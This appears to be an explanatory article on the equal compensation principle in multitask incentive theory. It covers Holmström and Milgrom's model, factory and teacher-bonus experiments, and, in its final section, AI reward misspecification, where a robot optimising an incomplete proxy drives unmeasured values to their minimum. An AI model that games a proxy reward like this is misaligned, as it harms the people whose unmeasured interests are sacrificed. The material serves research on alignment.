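# The equal compensation principle: multitask incentives and AI objectives

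## The principle and the economic model behind it

The equal compensation principle is a result in the economics of incentives about people who divide their effort among several tasks. If the next hour of work earns less on one task than on another, a person who can shift effort freely between them will stop doing the task that earns less. The usual example is a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters of such pay expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as creative thinking or skill in speaking and writing, and spend the time on the basic skills it covers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used this dispute to introduce a model in which the critics can be right. AI researchers have since applied the argument to the reward functions that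 train their systems.

In economists' terms, the school is the principal, who wants work done, and the teacher is the agent, who does it and chooses how. The marginal reward of a task is the extra reward the agent gets for one more unit of effort on it. Neglect means that the agent moves effort away from an unrewarded task but still does the measured one. For example, a teacher who gives up class discussion for spelling drill still teaches spelling. Gaming means raising the measure without doing the task behind it. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to statewide basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite her in a footnote on the distortions that testing can cause, but the critics of test-based pay they discuss had neglect in mind. Her case was gaming, because her students' scores gave no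 information about their basic skills.

### Where the name comes from

The term "equal compensation principle" comes from *Economics, Organization and Management* (1992), a textbook by Milgrom and John Roberts. Under the principle, if an employer cannot monitor how an employee divides time or attention between two activities, either both activities bring the employee the same marginal return or the one with the lower return gets no time. The 1991 paper doesn't use the term, but it includes the idea in a parenthesis about two tasks that draw on the same effort, where the agent "must equate the marginal return to effort in various tasks".

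This is a prediction about behaviour, but people often restate it as advice that an employer should pay equally for activities it values equally. The advice also assumes that the employer wants the same person to do both activities and can measure both well enough to pay for them. Even an employer that values one activity far more must offer equal marginal rewards if it wants any of the other done, and then tell the worker how to divide their effort between the two. An employer can also make the rates equal by paying nothing extra for either activity, and much of the 1991 paper is about when that is the best it can do.

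### The model

The agent chooses an amount of effort for each task, written t = (t₁, …, tₙ), and bears a private cost C(t). The principal receives an expected benefit B(t) but sees only signals of the efforts, x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the part determined by effort and ε is random noise. Some signals may be very noisy, and some tasks may leave no signal. Pay is linear in the signals, with a rate αᵢ for each unit of signal i plus a fixed amount β.

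Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that straight-line pay is the best form of pay for an agent who works continuously and watches the results come in. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the intuition with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. A salesperson who has already reached the target, or has no hope of reaching it, will hold sales back for next month. A constant rate per sale removes the reason to do so.

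To the agent, the contract is worth expected pay minus the cost of effort, minus a charge for bearing risk. That charge is ½r times the variance of pay, where r measures the agent's dislike of risk. To the principal, who does not mind risk, it is worth B(t) minus expected pay. Add the two and the pay cancels, which leaves the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½r × (variance of pay)

The fixed amount β has dropped out because it only determines how the two parties share the surplus. The best contract therefore maximizes the surplus, given that the agent will choose t in his own interest.

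What will he choose? Suppose each signal tracks its own task, so that μ(t) = t. The agent adds effort to task i as long as another unit brings in more than it costs him, and he stops where

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t),

with Cᵢ standing for the marginal cost of effort on task i. The condition holds for every task he works on. A task whose rate falls short of its marginal cost even at zero effort gets none.

### One pool of effort

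For most of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the private cost depends only on total effort, T = t₁ + t₂. It is natural to think of effort as hours of attention, with each hour adding the same cost whichever task it goes to. Both tasks then have the same marginal cost, C′(T), so the stopping condition can hold for both only if α₁ = α₂. If α₁ is larger, the agent can move one unit of effort from task 2 to task 1 and gain α₁ − α₂ without changing his total cost. This is true of every unit, however small the gap between α₁ and α₂, so he keeps moving effort until task 2 has none left.

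Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is risk-neutral and C = (T − 4)²/2, so he would put in 4 units of effort for their own sake and finds each further unit more unpleasant than the last. Suppose also that B = 4√(t₁t₂), so the principal gets nothing unless the agent puts some effort into both tasks. If the two rates are equal, the agent does not care how he divides his effort, and he divides it evenly because the principal asks him to.

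| Rate on task 1 | Rate on task 2 | Effort on tasks 1 and 2 | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 0 | 2 and 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 and 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 6 and 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 and 3 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

Paying for task 1 alone makes the agent work harder, 6 units instead of 4, but the extra work destroys value. Raising the rate for task 2 to 1.9, within five per cent of the rate for task 1, changes nothing. Setting both rates at 2 brings the surplus to 10, the highest these functions allow, but the principal must measure both tasks to do this. If task 2 leaves no usable signal, the principal can choose only between the first two rows, and the fixed wage is much better.

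The principle gives the direction in which effort moves, but the harm from neglecting a task depends on how much the principal needs that task. If the benefit changes to B = 2(t₁ + t₂), the principal values effort on the two tasks equally. An agent paid 2 for task 1 alone still abandons task 2, but the surplus is 10, because 6 units on task 1 are now worth 12.

The all-or-nothing result also depends on the agent having no preference of his own between the tasks. If a teacher enjoys running class discussions, that enjoyment works like a marginal reward, and a small test bonus may not outweigh it. For the same reason, a slight preference for either task would shift the even split in the last row toward that task.

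### Tasks that compete only in part

The general model also covers tasks that do not draw on a single pool of effort. Two tasks are substitutes if more effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. C₁₂ is this change in marginal cost, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

Take the teacher again, with basic skills as task 1 and higher-order thinking as task 2. Only task 1 has a measure, so α₂ = 0. Assume that the teacher does some of task 2 anyway, up to the point where a little more would begin to be a burden, which means C₂ = 0. Now let the school's bonus draw out one more unit of t₁. To keep C₂ at zero, t₂ has to change by

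−C₁₂ / C₂₂,

where C₂₂ is the rate at which task 2 gets more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. That number is positive. With substitutes, therefore, t₂ falls, though perhaps by only a fraction of a unit. With complements it rises: if preparing lessons on basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, a bonus on test scores produces more of both, and the usual prediction turns round. Where cost depends only on total effort, the ratio is one for one, and no bonus on task 1 is compatible with any effort on task 2.

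The best rate on the measured task follows from the same quantities:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit on each task, and σ₁² is the variance of the noise in the test. The numerator is the value of a unit of t₁ minus the value of the t₂ it displaces. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 3, a unit of reasoning is worth 4, and each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of reasoning. The net value is then 3 − 2 = 1, so even a perfectly accurate test would justify a rate of 1 rather than 3. If reasoning is worth 6, the right rate is zero. If it is worth more than 6, the formula gives a negative rate, and the school should in principle fine teachers for good scores. But teachers can always spoil scores without effort, so in practice the rate stops at zero.

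The denominator of the formula reflects the older, one-task reasons for keeping incentives low. A risk-averse agent dislikes pay that depends on a noisy test, so the principal has to compensate him for the risk. The bracketed term multiplying the noise is large when effort responds weakly to pay, in which case the principal gets little effort for the risk she imposes.

Whether the tasks are substitutes here depends only on the agent's costs. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that interactions in the benefit function have no similar effect. Basic skills and reasoning may be worth much more together than apart, as in the table's example, but a teacher who uses the same hours for both will still sacrifice one for the other.

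A poor measure of the second task is better than none, but it still lowers the best rate on the first. Holmstrom (2016), in *Lecture Slides* for a graduate course at MIT, analyzes a job in which quantity is measured perfectly and quality is measured with noise. The best rate on quality is p₁/(1 + rσ₁²C₁₁), which is its value p₁ with the usual discount for risk. The best rate on quantity is its value p₂ minus rσ₁²C₁₂ times the rate on quality. If both values are 10, rσ₁² and C₁₁ are 1, and C₁₂ is one half, the best rates are 5 on quality and 7.5 on quantity, even though quantity is measured perfectly. A small cut from the full rate of 10 on quantity is worthwhile because the last unit of output was barely worth its effort, while the quality the agent supplies instead is worth well more than the effort it takes.

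### Why a fixed wage can be best

Economists had long been puzzled that so many contracts contain no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home remodelling contracts, which rarely penalise delays, even though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner, penalty clauses would be easy to add, and commercial construction contracts often have them. Their explanation depends on the other parts of the builder's work. A commercial buyer can specify and check quality, but a homeowner mostly cannot check courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

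Proposition 1 of the paper formalizes this. The builder puts effort t₁ into the qualities that nobody can measure and t₂ into finishing on time, and pay can depend only on a measure of t₂. Both efforts draw on one pool, and the builder would willingly work up to some total t̄ without extra pay. Both are valuable, but the job is worthless without any t₁, so B(0, t₂) = 0 for every t₂. Under these conditions, the best linear contract has an incentive rate of zero.

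The proof compares three cases. If the rate is zero, the builder works t̄ and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows the homeowner's wishes and the homeowner gets the best split of t̄. If the rate is positive, the builder puts all his effort into speed, the measured task. The homeowner then gets no benefit, and the builder's costs are no lower than at a rate of zero, because t̄ is the amount of work he finds least costly. If the rate is negative, he avoids the measured task and works less than t̄ in total. The homeowner would do better if he spent all of t̄ on the unmeasured task, a split already available under the fixed wage. A rate of zero is therefore best, even if the builder is indifferent to risk, because risk plays no part in the comparison.

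The result depends heavily on t̄ being greater than zero. A builder who does nothing unless paid by the unit would deliver nothing for a fixed wage, and the homeowner would have no reason to hire him on any terms in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend the assumption by arguing that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. The other strong assumption is that the unmeasured task is indispensable. If it is merely useful, a muted incentive (a rate above zero but below what the measured task is worth) may work better than no incentive.

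### Measures that reward the wrong thing

So far, any available measure of a task has tracked that task, though with noise. George Baker, in work circulated in 1989 and published in 1992, studied a different problem, in which the measure responds to things the principal does not value. Holmström gives a simple case with no noise. The principal values only e₁, but the measure is e₁ + e₂, and he calls e₂ manipulation. If each activity costs the agent half its square, an agent paid α per unit of the measure will supply α units of each. The surplus is α − α², which is largest when α is one half. When α is 1, the surplus is zero because the cost of manipulation cancels the net gain from useful effort.

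In Baker's version, an agent learns something privately before acting. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) restates the logic for a manager who divides a firm's resources. Strong incentives make the manager use what she knows, which is good, but she also knows where spending will raise the performance measure without raising the output it is meant to reflect.

The same mathematics covers both gaming and neglect, with gaming treated as another task that has no value. The two still call for different responses. Better measurement of creative writing would reduce the incentive to drill spelling, but it would not stop a teacher from leaking answers. Holmström recounts the cheating in Atlanta's public schools, where investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers. He adds that the continuing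 debate over rewarding teachers is less about cheating than about problems such as teaching to the test. Teaching to the test can be either neglect or gaming, depending on whether students learn more than how to pass.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) repeats the standard summary of the literature that grew from these models, that the best incentive is weaker when the measure is worse. This is a sound rule of thumb, but it leaves out complements and everything a principal can change besides the rate of pay.

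### Changing the job instead of the pay

One alternative is to forbid activities that compete with the task. Suppose an hour of work is worth 10 to the employer, and the agent has a private pastime on company time that is worth 12t − 2t² to him for t hours. He spends time on it until another hour would be worth no more to him than his commission for an hour of work. At a commission of 4, he spends 2 hours on the pastime, which are worth 16 to him but would be worth 20 on the job, so the employer should ban it. At a commission of 9, he spends three quarters of an hour, which is worth slightly more to him than to the employer, so the employer should allow it. Bans are therefore a substitute for pay, and are most useful where poor measurement keeps the commission low. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure.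 Holmstrom gives his students the example of a company that blocks YouTube on its network.

Another option is to split the work. If one teacher handles basic skills and another handles reasoning, the school can pay the first for test scores without reducing the time spent on reasoning. In the paper's version, two identical agents divide a large number of small tasks. The best arrangement gives one agent all the hardest-to-measure tasks, with weak incentives and a lighter load, and the other all the easiest-to-measure tasks, with strong incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that they exaggerate how freely a principal can divide tasks this way. For example, a worker on piece rates can always work faster by taking less care, and the principal can't assign the care to a different worker.

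When a job's tasks can't be split between people, Chaigneau and Sahuguet propose choosing the agent by her preferences. A firm that measures profit well and environmental harm badly should hire a manager who cares more about the environment than the firm does, then tie her pay strongly to profit. Her concern for the environment limits the neglect that this pay would otherwise cause. The proposal departs from the 1991 advice to weaken all incentives when tasks compete for the agent's effort. It depends on the firm being able to tell what candidates care about.

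These problems can arise even when the agent is not averse to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that "risk aversion is not essential" to their analysis, and the agent in the table had none. In the one-task theory, an agent indifferent to risk is easy to motivate because the principal can let him keep everything he produces and charge him a fixed fee for the job. This works only if someone can observe what he produces well enough to give it to him. A school cannot give a teacher the lifetime value of her pupils' curiosity, and a bonus for the part of her work that it can measure will draw her away from the rest even if she is indifferent to risk.

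## What studies of paid workers have found

Neglect of the work that a pay scheme leaves out is hard to observe in an ordinary workplace, because researchers need good data on that work. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that an employer with the same data could pay for that work too, and the problem would disappear. In the cleanest test, a team checked the quality of factory work without telling the workers.

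### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment at five firms in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs on their own, such as packing GPS attachments or wedging components into clock modules. The firms counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most one unit in twenty for quality and kept no record of who had made it. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded each worker's mistakes hour by hour. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

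After a few hours of normal work, a random half of the workers in each session got a letter offering a bonus for the next six to eight hours. The other half got a letter that only thanked them for their hard work. Then the two halves swapped, so each worker's results with the bonus can be compared with her own without it. The bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay. In one session, workers earned an extra 0.2 yuan for each clock module beyond 700 in an hour, when the average was about 600.

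In the May 2015 draft, which uses 2,272 hourly observations, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent compared with the thank-you letter. Most of this effect came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Hong, Hossain and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2018, where the trade-off between quantity and quality is statistically significant only for workers on flat pay.

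| Bonus compared with thank-you letter | Flat hourly wage (64 workers) | Piece rate (62 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated change in output | +29.0% | +3.7% |
| Estimated change in defect rate | +97.0% | not significant |
| Average defect rate with letter only | 2.37% | 0.12% |
| Average defect rate with bonus | 3.16% | 0.13% |
| Share of bonus hours in which workers met the target | 87% | 31% |

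The large percentages for defects should be read with care because they come from a method that uses logarithms. Workers made no mistakes in about a quarter of the hours, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every defect rate. This makes the step from no defects to one look enormous. The plain averages changed less. Among flat-pay workers, the defect rate rose by about a third, from 2.4 of every 100 possible mistakes without the bonus to 3.2 with it. Across all 126 workers, the gap in the plain averages is only borderline significant (p = 0.06). Still, Hong and colleagues report qualitatively the same results when they run their regressions on the defect rates themselves.

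Flat-pay workers who received the thank-you letter worked about 21 per cent faster than before, and their estimated defect rate did not change, so they could speed up without getting careless. With the bonus, workers were about 50 per cent faster than before, and at that pace speed alone may have caused some of the extra defects. That would still fit the model, since it would make speed and care substitutes.

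### Why workers on piece rates hardly responded

Hong and colleagues explain the difference between the two groups with a version of the 1991 model. They assume that each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, by a growing amount. Extra effort is already hard for a worker who earns a piece rate, so a given bonus gets less extra output from her and takes less effort away from quality. They also speculate that the piece-rate workers were already close to the most they could produce.

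The data fit this account, but also others. The firms, not the researchers, decided who earned a flat wage and who earned a piece rate. Hong and colleagues argue that workers in these minor jobs are unlikely to have chosen their employer for its type of pay. But the two groups also did different jobs. The flat-pay workers mostly packed products, while the piece-rate workers produced clock parts and made very few mistakes under any scheme.

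The bonus also gave the two groups different incentives. It paid only for output above the hourly target, which piece-rate workers met in fewer than a third of their bonus hours. Workers with no hope of reaching the target earned no more for extra output than before. And since the piece-rate workers' output hardly rose, there was little neglect of quality to find. Their estimated defect rate rose by nearly half, but the margin of error easily includes no change. These results are weak evidence that piece rates protect quality, much weaker than the evidence that the bonus made flat-pay workers neglect it.

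### When workers expect someone to check

An earlier experiment at one of the same five firms, the electronics maker Wanlida, found no sign that workers neglected quality. *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory* (Hossain and List, 2009) followed 165 workers on fixed wages for almost six months. In most weeks of the experiment, a worker or team could earn a bonus of 80 yuan per worker, over a fifth of weekly pay, by reaching a target for average hourly output. Output rose in seven of the eight groups of workers, and defects did not measurably change. The teams knew that Wanlida checked their products rigorously. Some of the subjects were quality inspectors, and before the experiment the firm told them that it would now trace each faulty part to the inspector who had passed it.

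The explanation is probably that these workers expected someone to notice bad work, which was more visible than in the later experiment. Another difference was that the weekly bonus paid nothing for output beyond the target, so workers who were sure of reaching it had no reason to go even faster.

Hong and colleagues cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sándor that compares visible and less visible work by the same academic referees. When an economics journal paid referees to submit their reports on time, they became much faster. The quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knows their identities, did not decline. Their reports to the papers' authors, who don't know their identities, became slightly shorter.

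Who can see the work also matters. In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare began to publish some of the quality measures from its inspections of nursing homes, but not others. *Multitasking at work* (Bartel, 2017) describes a study in which the homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Government inspectors still saw both kinds, but the homes shifted resources toward the measures the public could now see. The study's data could not show whether residents were worse off overall.

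Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found that a piece rate can even improve quality. They hired 66 temporary workers through an agency to pack fundraising letters for two days. Some earned $9 an hour. The others earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour. Both groups packed 13 or 14 envelopes an hour, but the piece-rate workers made about 3 serious mistakes per 1,000 envelopes, such as mismatching a letter and its address label, while the hourly workers made 34. The piece-rate workers also made fewer than half as many errors in a tedious record-keeping task.

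Al-Ubaydli and colleagues propose that new workers treat the pay scheme as a clue about their employer. An employer who takes the trouble to count each worker's output probably checks for mistakes too. They tested this explanation in a laboratory, with students as managers and workers, and ran another field experiment to see whether workers had simply been grateful for the higher pay. They conclude that the signal about checking explains the result.

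This finding is weaker evidence against the equal compensation principle than it seems. The piece rate did not raise output, so there is no sign that it pulled effort towards speed. Workers may also stop believing that someone is checking their work if nobody is. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues note that workers can be sure an employer checks poorly only after a long time in the job. Temporary workers don't stay long enough to find out, but the regular employees in Fujian could.

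### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Two randomized trials have tested bonuses for teachers, the example Holmstrom and Milgrom began with. In western Kenya, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools, chosen at random from 100, if their pupils did well on district exams in 1998 and 1999. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) measured exam results and much else that the prizes did not reward.

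Scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but the gains on other exams were small and statistically insignificant. Pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned how to take the test. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but they were no more likely to be at school and set no more homework. The gains on the prize formula did not last beyond the programme.

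About two-thirds of the improvement under that formula came from higher exam attendance. To discourage dropping out, the charity gave any pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam a score of 15, when guessing would earn about 25. The dropout rate did not change, but a school could raise its average just by getting an otherwise absent pupil to take the exam and guess.

Later papers describe this trial differently. Hong and colleagues list it among the studies in which bonuses did not harm unrewarded outcomes. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, cite it as finding that teachers worked towards short-term scores and not long-term learning. Each description is partly accurate. The teachers responded narrowly, and partly by gaming, but Glewwe and colleagues did not find that they did less of anything else. The extra preparation sessions did not have to replace ordinary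 lessons, because the teachers had time to spare, missing about one school day in five, and the sessions usually took place in evenings, at weekends or during holidays.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman found broader gains in a larger trial in India, which covered 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of them could earn bonuses averaging about 3 per cent of annual salary if their pupils improved in maths and language, and the other 100 served as a comparison. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, for which there was no bonus. The teachers were absent as often as before but taught more when they were present. The 2009 version of *Teacher Performance Pay* also reports gains both on questions that tested understanding and on more mechanical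 ones.

They had explained beforehand why a bonus might do little harm in these schools. A bonus is most harmful where teachers already work hard and where pupils learn much less from test coaching than from good teaching. Neither condition seemed to hold. A national survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. Exams are so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from good teaching. They also designed the bonus to reward improvement by pupils at every level, so that teachers could not profit by concentrating on a few.

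Scores in an unrewarded subject can rise even if the teacher puts no more effort into it, because a pupil who reads better may learn more from the same science lesson, or even from a slightly worse one. The science results therefore do not show that maths and science are complements for the teacher. But however the teachers used their time, their pupils did no worse in the subjects the bonus left out.

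### Paying for the neglected work

Fewer studies test the advice economists draw from the model. Bartel describes an international law firm that had paid its partners only for the hours they billed to clients, so they had no reason to hand billable work to their teams, train junior lawyers or speak at conferences. The firm cut the commission on billable hours and added a bonus for this other work, which it assessed partly with objective measures and partly by judgement.

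As the model predicts, the partners then billed fewer hours and spent significantly more time on the other work. Members of their teams took over some of the billable work. Because the firm changed both rates at once, the study cannot separate the effect of the lower commission from that of the new bonus. Short-term profits from the team members' work rose, but the researchers could not estimate the long-term effect on the firm's profits.

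Lower pay for the measured task had a similar effect on doctors in Quebec, who moved from a fee for each service to a daily payment plus a smaller fee per service. They provided fewer services and spent longer on each. Bartel counts the extra time as better care, though time is only a rough measure of quality.

Adding measures doesn't always work so well. A multinational distributor of heating and plumbing products had paid branch staff bonuses based on branch profits. In one British division, it switched to a scorecard of 16 equally weighted measures, including customer satisfaction and staff retention. Sales rose, but so did costs, and profits improved only in branches with more experienced managers. Bartel's explanation is that people need to understand a complicated scheme before they can respond to it well. The equal weights may also have been a problem, because an hour of work may move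 one measure far more than another, so equal weights do not give equal marginal rewards for effort.

### Conditions and open questions

Neglect of the unpaid task was clearest in these studies when workers thought nobody would notice it and the bonus made them work much harder at something that competed with that task. The flat-pay workers in Fujian met all these conditions. The Wanlida workers expected checks, and the Kenyan teachers could add sessions without giving up lessons. However, these comparisons are between different jobs, countries and pay schemes. None of the workplace trials varied one condition while keeping the others fixed, and none directly measured how much harder effort on one task makes another.

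Most of the trials were also short. Each worker in Fujian had the bonus for about one day, and the letter described it as a short-term programme. Over a longer period, workers might find more ways to cut corners, or managers might notice the defects and start to inspect. The Kenyan teachers changed their behaviour more in the second year, after learning how the prizes worked, so a short trial can understate the response. Studies of firms that change their own pay schemes can run longer, but Bartel warns that a firm may make the change for reasons that also affect its results.

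The trials provide even less evidence about which contract is best. Hong and colleagues measured how workers respond to a bonus, and found that output net of defects still rose. Suppose a flat-pay worker makes 100 units in an hour and, for simplicity, that each unit gives her one chance to make a mistake. At the rates in the table, the bonus leads to 29 more units and fewer than two more defects. That might be acceptable to a firm that makes cheap wall clocks but not to one that makes burglar alarms. The experiment did not measure what a defect costs the firm, so it can't show whether the harm from lower quality outweighed the extra output.

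## Theories that treat an AI reward function as a contract

A firm that pays for output but does not specify care has an incomplete contract, one that does not cover every situation or action that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that AI designers are in much the same position. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to whatever the system might do, and an algorithm adjusts the system to earn more reward. Reward misspecification is a difference between this function and what the relevant people value. The paper argues that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" for the same reasons that contracts have gaps.

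### Why rewards have gaps

An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they cannot foresee everything, because drafting is costly, and because a court could not verify some of the terms they would like. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook some circumstances, economize on engineering, and want some things that no known learning technique can achieve. Two firms may also leave a gap deliberately because they plan to renegotiate when they know more, just as a designer may plan to revise a reward function.

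Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then apply the 1991 multitask model. Fetching coffee involves at least two tasks for a robot, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, though a designer may think of it as one. Designers of a self-driving car know that it has several tasks. They can fairly easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. They may therefore need to reward speed less strongly than they could. In some cases, designers should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward because they cannot reward other outcomes that matter.

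Law and custom fill in terms that a human contract leaves out, but reward functions lack this support. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase because she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel guilty if she broke it. The Wanlida workers, who kept up quality while earning a bonus for output alone, were probably responding to implied terms of this kind.

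Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to misspecification will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms. They do not propose building in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the setting. For example, the boxes may hold urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase may be sacred.

### When an incomplete reward does harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the analogy into a mathematical model. In the model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot changes the world step by step to increase a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for what the human wants but depends on only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

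Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. The numbers below are invented for this example, and each attribute has a minimum of zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True utility |
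|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which would raise its reward. A worker does the same when she shifts an hour from an unpaid task to a paid one. But a worker who neglects a task can at worst do none of it, whereas the robot can also use up what existed before it started.

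Under their main theorem, the loss has no limit when, for every utility level u, the possible states of the world worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. However low u is, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy will end at or below it, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

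The condition holds, for example, when attributes have diminishing value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources it uses. They show that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms and that raising an attribute always takes at least some minimum of resources. In the table, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the robot's trades raise utility. Midway, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and every later trade lowers utility.

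The human can therefore put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, watch what happens, and change the proxy or switch the robot off before the ranking changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the robot moves slowly enough between checks and does not waste resources. Another remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Combining the two leads to the best possible state.

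In reviews published by NeurIPS, reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) objected to both its theorems and its remedies. One wrote that the results depend heavily on the assumption that more of each attribute is always better, and that the theorems amount to fairly simple intuitions. Another pointed out that holding attributes constant is often undesirable. If a tree is growing nearby and the proxy does not mention its height, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back. The same reviewer objected that nobody can rank the attributes by sensitivity without knowing the true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could use it as the reward. This objection is slightly too strong, because the designer needs to know only which attributes matter most in the current state. But that is still a lot to know about attributes she left out because she had trouble specifying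 them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues almost any such objective causes a catastrophe, unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what she values. An incompetent system is safe. For instance, a coding agent making random changes to a power grid's software would struggle to get even one accepted. They prove that limiting capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes, much as stopping the recommender midway would.

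### A system that partly shares the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot responds to nothing but its proxy. A trained system may also have useful tendencies that its reward did not create, like the teacher who enjoys class discussions. The multitask model can allow for this. Suppose a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, and the principal gives quality i a weight of wᵢ. The reward gives it a weight of rᵢ if the evaluation measures it. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to the principal's own goals. The system then acts on these weights:

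- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured quality

Dividing a quality's weight by wᵢ gives a distortion index, D, which is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for any quality that earns a reward. If effort has diminishing returns, unmeasured qualities therefore get less effort than the principal would choose. They still get some, whereas in the one-pool model of 1991 they get none.

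For measured qualities, whether D is above or below 1 does not show whether the system puts in too much or too little effort, because the system always spends its whole budget and only relative weights matter. Suppose the principal values two qualities equally, so w = (1, 1), and the evaluation measures only the first, with r₁ = 0.5. Let λ be 0.5, the budget 1, and the output from effort e equal to 2√e. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.5. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight in this case, so the first quality gets 0.69 of the budget, when the ideal is 0.50. It gets too much effort even though its D is 0.75, because D for the second quality is even lower.

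Similarly, distortion does not necessarily grow as the evaluation covers fewer qualities. Suppose the principal values many qualities equally, and the reward gives each measured quality its correct weight (w = r = 1). The table gives the loss compared with the ideal division of effort, using the same output function.

| Share of qualities measured | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
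| None | 0% | 0% |
| One tenth | 3.5% | 42% |
| One third | 5.7% | 31% |
| Two thirds | 3.8% | 14% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

When nothing is measured, the system's weights are proportional to the principal's and it divides its effort perfectly, like the builder on a fixed wage. Partial measurement causes the loss, which is greatest at one-third coverage when λ is 0.5 and at about one-eleventh coverage when λ is 0.9. The loss keeps growing as coverage shrinks towards zero only when λ is 1, meaning that the system responds only to reward.

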